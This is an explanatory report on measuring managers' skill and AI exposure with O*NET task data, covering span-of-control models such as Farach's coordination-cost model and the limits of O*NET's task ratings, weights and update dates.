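# Measuring managerial skill and AI exposure with O*NET task data

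## Tasks, exposure and managers: the background

An occupation's AI exposure score measures how much AI could speed up its work, or how much people in that occupation already use AI. Economists compute these scores to identify where AI is likely to change work first. Most of the scores use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do.

This method is hard to apply to managers. They spend much of their week on coordination, such as checking progress, arranging schedules, passing on information and doing first reviews of other people's drafts. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, can now do a good deal of this work. Which jobs change as a result depends partly on managers' tasks and partly on how firms organize their managers, but O*NET has data only on the first of these.

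### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Through the 1990s, economists repeatedly found that firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. The usual explanation was that the technology favoured skill. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, objected that this labelled the correlation without explaining it. To work out what computers do, they treated a job as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people could do it but could not state the rules they followed. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque.

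In their model computers replace people in routine tasks and make nonroutine work more valuable. The production function is

Q = (R + C)^(1−a) × N^a

where Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour and a is a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine workers add together, because one does exactly what the other does. Nonroutine labour multiplies their sum. Suppose a is 0.5 and a firm starts with 100 units of routine input and 100 of nonroutine labour. One more unit of either adds about 0.5 units of output. Now let cheap computers push routine input up to 400. An extra unit of nonroutine labour then adds about 1, twice as much as before, while an extra unit of routine labour adds only 0.25.

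A machine can take over part of a job without being able to do all of it. Cash machines cannot verify a signature or make conversation, but they took over many of a bank teller's functions, such as counting out notes, and tellers kept the rest.

Autor and colleagues tested the idea on US data from 1960 to 1998, using task ratings from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the government handbook that O*NET later replaced. The shift from routine to nonroutine work was concentrated in the industries that computerized rapidly. They estimate that changes in tasks explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998, and that almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose titles stayed the same, which can't be measured by counting the workers who hold each title.

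The 2003 paper listed coordinating and managing other people among the tasks that computers would make more valuable, since nobody could write such work down as rules. That argument has aged because current AI models learn from examples and don't need the rules. Machines can now drive taxis through cities and read handwriting. Exposure research therefore still treats jobs as bundles of tasks, but it no longer divides those tasks into routine and nonroutine. Instead, it assesses whether AI can help with each task.

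The list of tasks comes from O*NET, the database the U.S. Department of Labor uses to describe the knowledge, skills and abilities each occupation requires and the work people do in it. A typical entry is a task, such as preparing a staff schedule, rated for importance and frequency. O*NET also groups tasks into work activities, which are broader actions that many occupations share. The ratings come from surveys of workers and from occupational experts, and the August 2026 release has such data for 912 occupations, according to the O*NET Resource Center's *What's New?* (2026) page. Because O*NET covers the whole economy in one format, researchers use it almost by default. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, a review for the O*NET programme, found that 16 of the 19 core studies they examined used it.

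### Exposure, adoption and displacement

*Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, defines exposure broadly as the potential for AI to interact with a job. Building an index requires a more exact definition. The most widely cited scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who counted a task as exposed if a tool built on a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Exposure Scores*). This test does not measure whether anyone uses such a tool, or what happens to the job if they do.

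The office manager of a dental practice might spend four hours of a forty-hour week drawing up the staff rota. If an AI tool could draft the rota in one hour, the task is exposed, even if nobody at the practice has heard of the tool. Adoption happens when the manager starts using it, which may take years if the holiday calendar sits in a program the tool cannot read. Adoption raises productivity only if the total time falls, so a manager who spends three hours correcting a one-hour draft gains nothing. Displacement means that somebody loses hours or a job, or that the practice hires one person fewer. A saving of three hours a week is too small for that, and the manager would probably spend the time chasing unpaid bills. But if a chain owned fourteen such practices, the tool would free 42 hours a week, and the chain could move all its scheduling to one office and cut a post.

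Exposure predicts AI adoption much better between countries than between occupations. In *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), national exposure estimates account for 77% of the variation between countries in use of Anthropic's Claude, 81% for OpenAI's usage statistics and 61% for Microsoft's measure of AI adoption. Countries with a lot of office work also tend to be rich and well connected, which probably raises AI use regardless of how exposed particular tasks are. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that exposure alone accounts for 14% of the variation in adoption between occupations. Their index, which also includes workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using the AI, accounts for almost 60%. For questions about managers, the relevant comparison is between occupations, where exposure is a weak guide to use. In Brookings' *Research on AI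 and the labor market*, for example, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current usage.

Productivity gains from AI are smaller in settings closer to ordinary work. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports gains of 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments, and generally lower figures in natural experiments.

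Losing a task is also different from losing a job. The European survey behind *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) has separate questions on whether technology has removed some of a worker's tasks and whether it has created new ones, and a worker can answer yes to both. The Brookings review contains two comparisons of job outcomes that point in opposite directions. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in payroll records that employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found in the government's household survey that unemployment rose less for workers in such occupations. Neither result shows that AI was the cause, since exposed occupations also differ from others in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can work from home.

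### What managers do

Within a firm, managers rather than prices determine which jobs workers do. Minni (2024), in *Making the Invisible Hand Visible*, measured the value of this allocation using ten years of personnel records on about 200,000 white-collar workers and 30,000 managers at a multinational firm. She classed managers as good if the firm had promoted them unusually young, and followed teams as managers rotated between them. Workers who went from a weaker manager to a good one made 30% more sideways moves to other jobs in the firm than workers who went from one weaker manager to another, and earned 30% more seven years later. Most of the pay gain came through the sideways moves, which suggests that the good managers had noticed which jobs suited their workers.

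Managers also handle exceptions and pass on information. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) starts from the difficulty of matching a problem with a person who can solve it. In this account, production workers therefore learn to solve common problems, and the hierarchy routes rarer ones up to specialists.

The rest of the work is judging and developing people. In *The Value of Bosses*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2012) studied 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses in a large service company where computers recorded each worker's output. These bosses mostly taught and motivated workers, and did little hiring or assigning of tasks. Replacing a boss from the bottom tenth in quality with one from the top tenth raised a team's output by about as much as adding one worker to a team of nine.

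Both sets of bosses are managers, but one added value by moving people between jobs and the other by coaching them in the jobs they had. Harter's *Span of Control*, an analysis for the polling firm Gallup, reports that 97% of US managers also do some individual work, such as serving customers, and that the median manager spends 40% of their time on it. Any task list for a managerial occupation mixes reassigning people, coaching them and individual work.

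### Spans and layers

The span of control is the number of people who report directly to one manager, and a layer is a level of the hierarchy. If every manager has the same span, the number of management layers is the logarithm of the number of workers divided by the logarithm of the span, rounded up. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) uses this formula. For a firm with 400 production workers, it gives the following, with any fraction of a manager rounded up to a whole one.

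| Span of control | Managers at each level, from the bottom | Management layers | Managers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100, 25, 7, 2, 1 | 5 | 135 |
| 8 | 50, 7, 1 | 3 | 58 |
| 16 | 25, 2, 1 | 3 | 28 |

Raising the span from 4 to 8 removes two layers and 77 managers. Raising it from 8 to 16 removes more than half of the remaining managers but no layers, so a researcher who counts only layers could conclude that nothing had changed. The third layer disappears only at a span of 20, when 20 managers can report to a single boss.

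Real firms are less regular. Harter puts the average US span at 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier, but the median has stayed at about five or six. A minority of very large teams pulls up the average. In *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015) sorted the employees of French manufacturing firms into layers by occupation, with production workers and clerks at the bottom. They found at most four layers. Firms that reorganized mostly added or dropped one layer at a time.

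The way a manager's time divides among subordinates limits the span of control. Lazear and colleagues model a boss's effect on each worker as the boss's quality divided by N^θ, where N is the size of the team and θ lies between 0 and 1. At θ = 1 the boss works like a private tutor, and doubling the team halves the effect on each worker. At θ = 0 the boss works like a lecturer, and the effect on each worker is the same whatever the size of the team. Software that sends everyone the same clear briefing moves some of the job towards lecturing, but talking with someone about why their work has slipped stays closer to tutoring.

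### Tasks within jobs, links between jobs

An exposure index scores the tasks within each job. A coordination-compressing tool is software that reduces the share of a manager's time each additional subordinate takes. It changes the links between jobs, and its effects can appear in jobs other than the one where people use it.

In the model that guides Caliendo and colleagues, workers solve the problems they know how to solve and ask a manager about the rest. If each worker meets one problem a day, the number of first-line managers a firm needs is the number of workers, times the share of problems they pass up, times the days a manager spends on each. A firm with 400 workers who pass up a quarter of their problems, each taking a manager half a day, needs 400 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 50 managers, or one for every 8 workers. The firm would need 25 managers if an AI assistant answered half of the questions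 workers used to pass up, or if a tool instead halved the time managers spend on each question.

The organization chart is the same in both cases, but the exposure scores would differ. Workers use the first tool, so any measured exposure would be in their tasks, even though the jobs lost are the managers'. With the second tool, the managers' tasks count as exposed, but all 50 managers get the same score, including the 25 who will stay and manage twice as many people.

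Autor and colleagues noted in 2003 that their model covered shifts of tasks within given jobs but left out changes in how firms organize production, which they expected to push in the same direction. Farach objects that task-based models of AI still hold spans of control, management layers and reporting lines fixed. Lund and colleagues make a related point about task lists, which record the items of work but not the "connective tissue" between them. They cite a replication by Yin and colleagues that applied the 2023 scoring rules with three newer AI models, whose scores differed most for supervisory roles and for jobs that mix cognitive with physical work.

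How far firms reorganize in practice is still unclear. In software development, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found evidence that people who adopt AI shift time from project management and coordination to technical work. They often found little organizational change in traditional companies, even where individuals had become more productive.

A researcher who wants to measure the effect of a coordination tool first has to decide whether to study the tasks in a job, a person's skill as a manager or the shape of the hierarchy, and then find out what data O*NET has on it. The next steps are to score managerial work and managerial skill, and then exposure to AI. Some exposure scores are based on judgments of what AI could do and others on records of what people use it for, and the researcher has to check how well each kind fits managers. Data on firms' own hierarchies and their adoption of AI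 have to come from elsewhere. With these data, the researcher can estimate effects from the exposure scores, and then look for a design that separates the effect of the coordination tool from the effects of everything else that changed in the same years.

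## Deciding what has to be measured

To measure how a coordination tool affects a firm, a researcher needs a theory of what limits how many people one manager can lead. In most recent models, the limit is the manager's time.

### Questions and the time they take

Garicano's theory starts from individual problems. Workers solve the common ones and pass the rest up to managers. Learning to solve a rare problem takes as much effort as learning to solve a common one, so a person working alone learns only those that come up often enough to justify the effort. In a firm, a manager can learn to solve the rarer problems and use that knowledge for a whole team.

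Each request takes h units of the manager's time. The manager spends that time even without knowing the answer, because somebody has to understand the question first. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, their survey of this research, write the limit on a team as

1 ≥ h × n × (1 − F)

where n is the number of workers, who each meet one problem per unit of time, and F is the share of problems they solve themselves. The largest possible span is therefore 1 / (h × (1 − F)). In the earlier example, where workers pass up a quarter of their problems and each takes half a day, this gives a span of 8, or 16 if a tool halves the time.

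The firm probably won't reach a span of 16, because when help takes less time, it becomes worth hiring workers who know less and ask more often. If the share of problems they passed to their manager rose from 25% to 40%, the span would be only 10.

*Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg 2005, a working paper published as an article in 2006) had already applied the theory to an economy of people with different abilities, comparing the effects of two kinds of technology. Easier communication widens managers' spans of control and adds layers of management, while production workers learn less. Pay gaps shrink among workers but grow between top managers and everyone else. Easier access to knowledge, such as through better databases and search, also widens spans of control. But people at every layer then solve more problems themselves, pay gaps grow within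 each layer, and the number of layers can fall.

A study has to record what the tool does, because neither a wider span of control nor the number of layers shows which kind of tool a firm has adopted. With a fixed workforce, a wider span means fewer layers, but in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model teams can grow, and easier communication then adds layers.

Their theory also predicts that the ablest managers lead the ablest workers, since easy questions waste an expert's time. The 2014 survey cites evidence of this sorting in US law firms. A strong team's output therefore reflects its members' skill as well as its manager's, so researchers can't use raw team output to measure managerial skill.

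### The cost of one more subordinate

Farach's 2026 model leaves out the problems and starts from the coordination cost c, the share of a manager's time that each additional subordinate uses up. If each subordinate takes a tenth of the week, the manager can lead ten people, so the span is 1/c. AI lowers the cost as follows:

c = f + (c0 − f) / (1 + gamma × K × s^beta)

Here c0 is the cost per subordinate before AI, K is the amount of AI agent capital, and gamma sets how quickly that capital reduces the cost. The manager's skill, s, runs from 0 to 1. The skill complementarity, beta, is how much more a higher-skilled manager gains from the same AI. The residual floor, f, is the part of the cost that AI never removes, because a person must still make certain decisions.

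Farach's simulations set c0 at 0.3 and gamma at 1, so before AI every manager can lead 3.3 people. If K rises to 5 and there is no floor, the cost for a manager of skill 1 falls to 0.3 / 6 = 0.05, and the span rises to 20. For a manager of skill 0.5 with the same software, the gain depends on beta. If beta is 0.2, this manager gets 87% of the benefit (0.5^0.2 = 0.87) and reaches a span of 17.8. If beta is 3, the manager gets an eighth of the benefit (0.5^3 = 0.125) and reaches a span of 5.4.

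A floor of 0.06 changes these numbers a good deal. At K = 5, the manager of skill 1 spends 0.06 + 0.24 / 6 = 0.10 of their time on each worker, which gives a span of 10. The span cannot rise above 1 / 0.06 = 16.7, however much AI is added.

| Manager | Before AI | K = 5, no floor | K = 5, floor 0.06 | K = 100, floor 0.06 | Ceiling, floor 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 1 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
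| Skill 0.5, beta 0.2 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Skill 0.5, beta 3 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 12.9 | 16.7 |

Farach assumes managers keep a fixed share of what their teams produce, so pay rises with span. If workers' share is 0.65 and teams are equally good on average, a manager's pay is proportional to span raised to the power 0.65. With K = 5 and no floor, a manager of skill 1 then earns 2.3 times as much as a manager of skill 0.5 if beta is 3, but only 8% more if beta is 0.2.

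If both managers have the same floor, this gap eventually closes because they approach the same ceiling, and beta affects only how long the less skilled one takes to catch up. If skilled managers have lower floors, perhaps because they make the hard decisions faster, the gap lasts. In one of Farach's examples, the floor is 0.005 divided by skill, so a manager of skill 1 can eventually lead 200 people and a manager of skill 0.5 only 100, whatever beta is.

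The February 2026 version of the model had no floor. Farach acknowledged that the work of checking and auditing might impose one, but expected a floor only to slow the widening of spans. The September version shows that floors determine how unequal managers' pay is in the long run. It also corrects an earlier proposition that pay inequality among managers always rises faster when beta is higher. With two managers of skill 0.25 and 0.5, inequality at first grows fastest when beta is 1, and more slowly when it is 3. A researcher therefore can't infer beta from how quickly pay inequality among managers grows.

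Nobody has measured the floor. Farach discusses *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can choose the better direction at a decision point in a long project. The questions get harder as the time horizon lengthens, which is some reason to think that long-range decisions will stay with people for a while. But the questions come from existing runs in software engineering and machine learning, so the results can't show how long a manager takes over a decision or whether the manager would choose better. Training also improved the AI's choices, so a floor that exists today could fall.

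Farach's definition of the floor is narrow, too. It covers only decisions where a firm can't try both options side by side and wait for the evidence, because doing so would be irreversible, too expensive or too slow.

Farach presents the simulations as illustrations. The main one is a newsroom with 20 managers and 400 potential workers. Before AI, the managers can lead only 67 people, so more than 80% of the workers are unemployed. Most of the fall in overall inequality comes from hiring these unemployed workers as managers' spans widen, which could not happen in an economy near full employment. The starting span of 3.3 workers per manager is also below the median of five or six that Harter reports for US managers.

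### Spans that shrink before they widen

In Farach's model, more AI always widens spans. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, predict that spans can shrink first and widen later. They hold the communication cost fixed but, like Garicano, let the firm choose how much its workers know. In their model, senior experts answer junior workers' questions, and the span is the number of junior workers per expert.

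Even before AI is introduced, hiring less knowledgeable workers can narrow spans. With the wage values that Xu and colleagues use in their charts, the most profitable workers can solve a share of problems equal to 0.81t, where t is the expert time each question takes. At t = 0.8, workers solve 65% of problems alone and the span is 3.6. At t = 0.5, they solve only 41% and the span falls to 3.4. At t = 0.25, the span widens to 5.0. So in this model, reducing the expert time per question widens spans only once that time is already fairly low.

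AI introduces errors that somebody has to find and correct. Xu and colleagues consider four uses of AI: doing workers' tasks, helping workers do them, answering questions in place of experts, and helping experts answer them. In each case, the span of control can fall and then rise as the AI improves.

Suppose first that AI does the easiest tasks, while workers check its output and redo whatever is wrong. The firm needs fewer workers, but the experts get as many questions as before, so the span, or number of workers per expert, falls. As the AI takes on harder tasks, the firm has to hire workers who know enough to check them. These workers rarely need an expert, so the span rises. With values from one of the charts and an error rate of 10%, the span starts at 3.4, falls to 3.25 when the AI does 36% of tasks, and reaches 5.8 when it does 80%. The initial drop is under 4%, too small to notice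 in most personnel records.

The span falls much more when AI answers the workers' questions and experts check the results. If an expert spends 0.8 units of time answering a question and 0.3 checking an AI answer, with the same 10% error rate, adoption becomes profitable once the AI can solve the easiest 48% of problems. At that point the firm replaces workers who can solve 65% of problems alone with cheaper workers who can solve 31%. The span drops from 3.6 to 2.1 and doesn't recover until the AI can solve 96% of problems.

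Researchers who followed such a firm for only a year or two after adoption would find more managers per worker and might conclude that the tool had failed, even though the firm was saving on wages. These numbers come from a model with two layers and invented costs, so real firms may not behave this way. The mechanism depends on firms changing whom they hire, so a study of spans should also track the skill or pay of new workers. If spans narrow while hiring standards stay the same, something else must explain the change.

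### Five quantities

To test Farach's model, a study needs data on five things.

| Quantity | What the researcher has to find out |
|---|---|
| Adoption (K) | Which managers use which tool, since when and how heavily |
| Managerial skill (s) | How much each manager raised the output of a team before the tool arrived |
| Skill complementarity (beta) | How much more the span grows for skilled managers than for others with the same tool |
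| Residual floor (f) | How much time per subordinate the remaining decisions take, for each manager |
| Span of control (1/c) | How many people report to each manager, before and after adoption |

The researcher can't observe beta and has to estimate it from the other four. With no floor, the proportional growth in a manager's span equals gamma × K × s^beta. In the example with beta at 3, the span of the manager with skill 1 grew by 500%, from 3.3 to 20, and the span of the manager with skill 0.5 grew by 62.5%. The first manager has twice the skill and eight times the growth, and 2^3 = 8, so beta must be 3.

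The same calculation gives the wrong beta if the researcher ignores a floor. With f at 0.06, the two spans grow to 10 and 4.8, gains of 200% and 44%. Their ratio is 4.5, which gives a beta of about 2.2 although the true value is still 3. The estimate also depends on the scale of the skill measure. If a personnel score put the less skilled manager at 0.25 instead of 0.5, the original eightfold difference would give a beta of 1.5. An estimate of beta therefore means little without its skill scale, and estimates from studies with different scales can't be compared directly.

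Adoption and the floor are also hard to separate. A manager of skill 1 has a span of 10 at K = 5 with a floor of 0.06, and also at K = 2 with no floor. The difference appears only with further adoption. If K doubles, the span rises to 12.2 in the first case and 16.7 in the second. A survey that asks only whether a firm uses AI can't distinguish these cases, and neither can spans measured at a single date.

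Managers' other work complicates the measurement of spans. An extension of Farach's model allows a fixed share of a manager's time to go to duties that don't depend on team size, which reduces the span by the same share. Harter's median manager spends 40% of the week on individual work. If that time is fixed, a span of 20 becomes 12, and the ceiling of 16.7 becomes 10. Two managers with the same coordination cost can therefore have quite different spans if one of them also serves customers.

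Researchers must also decide whom to count. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) describes firms that use AI agents as workers under human managers, and others that put AI in the managerial role. By the usual definition, a manager who leads five people and directs thirty agents has a span of control of five, which leaves out most of what that manager coordinates.

### Why occupation scores are not enough

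In the February version, Farach wrote that researchers could turn these constructs into measurable variables with O*NET task taxonomies and AI exposure indices. Farach left open how to identify the causal effect of a coordination tool, which is the subject of the study designs discussed later. In the September version, Farach is more cautious, writing that occupation-level indices alone do not resolve the measurement problems and that the floor in particular requires tests within firms of how long managers take to decide.

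O*NET gives each occupation a single score, but the model is about differences between managers who may hold the same job title, such as one who reaches a span of 20 and one who stops at 5.4. O*NET can rate how much managing their occupation requires, but both managers get the same rating. Without variation in measured skill within the occupation, we can't estimate beta. Comparing occupations doesn't help much, because a construction supervisor and a bank's regional manager differ in far more than skill.

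Exposure is also a poor proxy for adoption. Lindenlaub and colleagues found that it only weakly predicts use, even between occupations. It also can't be used to tell which individual managers have the tool.

The floor is even harder to infer from task scores, since the most common scoring rule tests only whether AI would at least halve the time a task takes. Suppose a manager's work with each subordinate were a single task taking 0.3 of the manager's time. A tool that cut this to 0.10 would earn the same score as one that cut it to 0.05, but the manager could lead 10 people with the first tool and 20 with the second. O*NET rates the importance and frequency of tasks, but it has no data on how many minutes a task takes per subordinate, or how many of those minutes go to decisions the manager can't hand over.

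## Reading the O*NET data

An O*NET release is a set of tables linked by occupation code. Their numbers come from different sources and dates, and use different scales. A researcher who combines the tables without checking for these differences can end up averaging years-old survey answers with recent AI estimates.

### Occupations, tasks and activities

Each occupation has a code, such as 11-9041.01 for managers who run biofuels research programmes. The first six digits come from the Standard Occupational Classification, which official statistics on pay and employment also use. The last two mark a specialty. O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) lists 1,016 titles, but the programme collects data on only 923 of them. Many of the others are catch-all titles, such as "Managers, All Other".

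Codes starting with 11 cover management occupations. First-line supervisors are grouped with the workers they supervise, so supervisors of shop staff, for example, have a code starting with 41. A study of managers that keeps only the 11 codes therefore leaves out many of the people who run teams from day to day.

Pay and employment data usually stop at six digits, so researchers have to average the specialties. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, averaged 911 detailed occupations into 786 and gave each specialty equal weight, because nobody publishes employment figures for specialties. A specialty with a few thousand workers can therefore affect the average as much as one with half a million.

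O*NET lists about 20 tasks for each occupation. Its *Task Statements* has 18,838 tasks in release 31.0, from August 2026, up from 18,796 in release 30.2. Each task can have three kinds of rating. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who do the task at all. Importance runs from 1 to 5. For frequency, respondents choose one of seven answers, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more".

A task is core if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3. All other tasks are supplemental. A task can be supplemental if almost all workers do it but consider it minor, or if only half of workers do it but those who do it consider it vital. Negotiating with a union could be an example of the second case for plant managers.

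O*NET's *Task Ratings* has nine rows for every rated task: seven for frequency, one for importance and one for relevance. Its 165,780 rows therefore cover 18,420 tasks. The other 418 tasks have no ratings, so a researcher who weights tasks by their ratings has to drop them or guess their weights.

Each task is specific to one occupation, so O*NET uses work activities to compare occupations. Release 30.3 has 41 generalized activities, 332 intermediate activities and 2,087 detailed activities. Each detailed activity belongs to one intermediate activity, which belongs to one generalized activity. For example, "Perform recruiting or hiring activities" is an intermediate activity under the generalized activity of staffing organizational units. A task can link to several detailed activities.

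Only the 41 generalized activities have their own ratings. To measure how much recruiting an occupation involves, a researcher has to add up the tasks linked to recruiting, so the total depends partly on how the task list is written. An occupation whose list splits recruiting into four statements will appear to involve more of it than one whose list covers it in a single broad statement.

### Who supplies the ratings

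| Data | Who supplies the ratings | Scales |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Workers in the occupation, or occupational experts | Importance, relevance, frequency |
| 41 generalized work activities | Workers or experts | Importance (1–5), level (0–7) |
| Work context, 57 items | Workers or experts | Mostly five answers, scored 1–5 |
| 35 skills and 52 abilities | Eight trained analysts | Importance (1–5), level (0–7) |
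| Work styles | AI combined with expert review | Effect on performance (−3 to +3) |

Importance is how much an item matters to the job, and level is how demanding the item is in that job. O*NET anchors the level scale with examples. For written expression, level 1 is a note reminding someone to take food out of the freezer, and level 4 is a job recommendation for a subordinate.

The programme uses published employment statistics to identify the industries that employ an occupation, samples workplaces there in waves, and asks employees to fill in a questionnaire. According to O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), the sample has to cover industries with at least half of the people in the occupation. The programme lowered this minimum from 80% after finding no systematic difference between estimates at the two levels. This finding is reassuring for most jobs, but general managers work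 in nearly every industry, so the sample may miss a large part of them.

When workers in an occupation are hard to reach through their workplaces, the programme asks experts instead. For fire-prevention engineers, 26 experts responded, half of those approached, and 25 of them had at least ten years' experience. Such people know the job well but may describe it as it was when they learned it.

Each worker fills in one of four questionnaires, so different managers rate the work context and the work activities of a job. Nobody can therefore check whether people who lead larger groups also spend more time resolving conflicts. Dividing the questions among workers also keeps samples small. In the dictionary's examples, 20 painters rated a work context item and about 60 shuttle drivers rated a task.

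O*NET flags imprecise estimates and advises users to consider leaving them out. It flags a survey estimate if fewer than ten people answered, if fewer than 15 answered and all gave the same answer, or if the standard error is more than half the estimate. When Yu dropped the flagged items, loan interviewers and clerks had no ratings left in one of the study's three groups of working conditions. Expert ratings have no standard errors and no flags, so removing flagged items leaves every expert rating in, however few experts answered.

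Standard errors for skills also need to be read differently. Farm equipment mechanics have an importance rating of 2.75 for the skill of coordination, with a standard error of 0.16. The error measures how closely the eight analysts agreed, not how much the mechanics' jobs differ.

The analysts' ratings are not independent of the surveys. Psychologists have linked the skills and abilities to related work activities, and analysts use these links when they rate an occupation. High scores for both a coordination skill and a coordination activity in the same occupation are therefore weaker confirmation than they seem, which is a problem for anyone building a composite of managerial items.

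### From frequency answers to time shares

An exposure index needs a weight for each task to compute an occupation's average score. The natural weight is the share of working time the task takes. O*NET does not publish that share, so researchers have tried to derive it from survey answers about how often workers do each task.

*Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (Brandes and Wattenhofer, 2016) gives each of the seven frequency answers a value within each job, chosen so that the tasks' shares of the job add up to 1. If "hourly or more" has a value of 0.1 in some job, then a task for which every respondent answers "hourly or more" makes up 10% of that job.

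Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, instead estimate how often workers do each of 12,495 tasks and divide each frequency by the occupation's total. The results are shares of time only if every task in an occupation takes equally long, which they explicitly assume.

The calculation needs a number for each answer. Suppose the seven answers mean 1, 4, 24, 100, 250, 750 and 2,000 times a year. For one shuttle driver task, 83% of the drivers who do it answered "daily", 7% "hourly or more", and most of the rest less than daily. The average is then 357 times a year, and the 7% who answered "hourly or more" account for 140 of those, or 39%.

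This makes the result fragile. With only 61 answers, the 95% confidence interval for that 7% runs from 0.8% to 40%. The average would be about 250 times a year at the lower end and about 945 at the upper end. If only some workers do a task, the average also has to be multiplied by the task's relevance.

The choice of weights can change a manager's score more than any disagreement about AI. The table lists five tasks for an invented supervisor. Each task's exposure is its half-credit score, which is 1 if an AI system alone could halve the time the task takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

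| Task | Type | Times a year | Hours each time | Exposure score | Share by frequency | Share by hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer staff questions in person | Core | 750 | 1/3 | 0 | 67.9% | 25% |
| Review status reports | Core | 250 | 1 | 1 | 22.6% | 25% |
| Prepare the staff schedule | Core | 100 | 3 | 0.5 | 9.0% | 30% |
| Write a round of appraisals | Core | 4 | 40 | 1 | 0.4% | 16% |
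| Draft the budget request | Supplemental | 1 | 40 | 1 | 0.1% | 4% |

With equal weights, the supervisor's average exposure is 3.5 / 5 = 0.70. Counting core tasks twice, as Eloundou and colleagues do, gives 6 / 9 = 0.67. Weighting by frequency gives 0.28, because the frequent questions from staff dominate the average. Weighting by hours gives 0.60. In this case, frequency weights are much less accurate than equal weights, even though they come from survey data and look more rigorous.

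Real managers may well resemble this one, since their frequent tasks tend to be short conversations, while rare ones, such as budgets and appraisals, can take days. Weighting by frequency treats all tasks as equally long, which gives the conversations too much weight. If AI is better at drafting documents than at talking to staff, these weights will understate how much of a manager's time it could affect.

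*Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) tries to fix this by estimating how long each task takes each time and multiplying by its frequency. The first estimates added up to more hours than people report working in the government's household survey, so the method also caps each occupation's total at its actual working day. The cap does not identify which durations were wrong. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed*, use the frequency-based shares for their own exposure index, and note that another index, built from Claude usage, relies on the model's estimates of how long each task takes. Since no public dataset has true durations, a study of managers should report its results under at least two sets of weights.

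### How old the numbers are

According to the update summary from O*NET (2026), the programme updated all 923 occupations in 2025. This count includes any change to an occupation's entry, such as new job titles from postings or interest ratings from machine learning, so it does not mean that O*NET surveyed every occupation that year. The August 2025 release had new task ratings for only 78 occupations.

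The pace has since picked up. O*NET's notes for release 31.0 list new task ratings for 205 occupations, new work activity and work context ratings for 177, and new skill and ability ratings for 157. The three August releases before it had new task ratings for 90, 80 and 78 occupations. Collecting new task ratings for all 911 occupations would take about eleven years at that earlier pace and between four and five years at the 2026 pace.

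These four releases cover at most 453 different occupations, so at least half of all occupations have task ratings that O*NET published before August 2023, which was within nine months of ChatGPT's launch. The release notes do not count managers separately, but unless O*NET has prioritised them, about half of managerial occupations will have ratings this old.

The date column of the ratings table shows when O*NET updated each rating, which is some time after workers answered the survey. A researcher should check these dates for managerial occupations before using the ratings, and keep them as a variable, because an occupation that looks unchanged by AI may not have been surveyed again.

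Comparing two releases brings other problems. Release 29.0 raised the minimum relevance a task needs to stay on the list from 10% to 25%. This affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations that had no new survey, so a task could disappear even though workers still did it. O*NET also reworded the examples that define the level scale for knowledge and work activities, so levels from before and after October 2024 may not be comparable. When O*NET adopted its current occupation codes, it gave 53 occupations averages from the older occupations they replaced until it could survey them. These averages are labelled "Analyst - Transition".

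These problems matter because jobs change a lot even when their titles don't. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* built a panel of 170 job characteristics from O*NET questionnaires that workers had completed consistently since 2003. Between 2005 and 2015, changes within occupations altered what workers do more than movement between occupations did. O*NET can therefore measure change over a decade if the questions stay the same, but it is much less useful for measuring change caused by a tool that spread through firms in the past eighteen months.

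### What O*NET cannot show

The frequency answers partly show how much workers in the same occupation differ. For example, 7% of shuttle drivers do a task hourly that most do daily. But the tables do not show whether those drivers work for different firms, or whether they also do other tasks more often.

For managers, the largest gap in O*NET is data on hierarchy. It doesn't record how many people report to a manager, who the manager reports to or how many layers the firm has. One work-context item covers coordinating or leading others, but a supervisor of three and a supervisor of thirty could both rate this as extremely important.

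Other surveys fill a little of this gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes seven questions about job tasks in two long-running surveys of American workers. One question asks how much time a person spends managing or supervising. Because each worker answers individually, researchers can compare people in the same occupation, which O*NET does not allow, but they still cannot see who works for whom.

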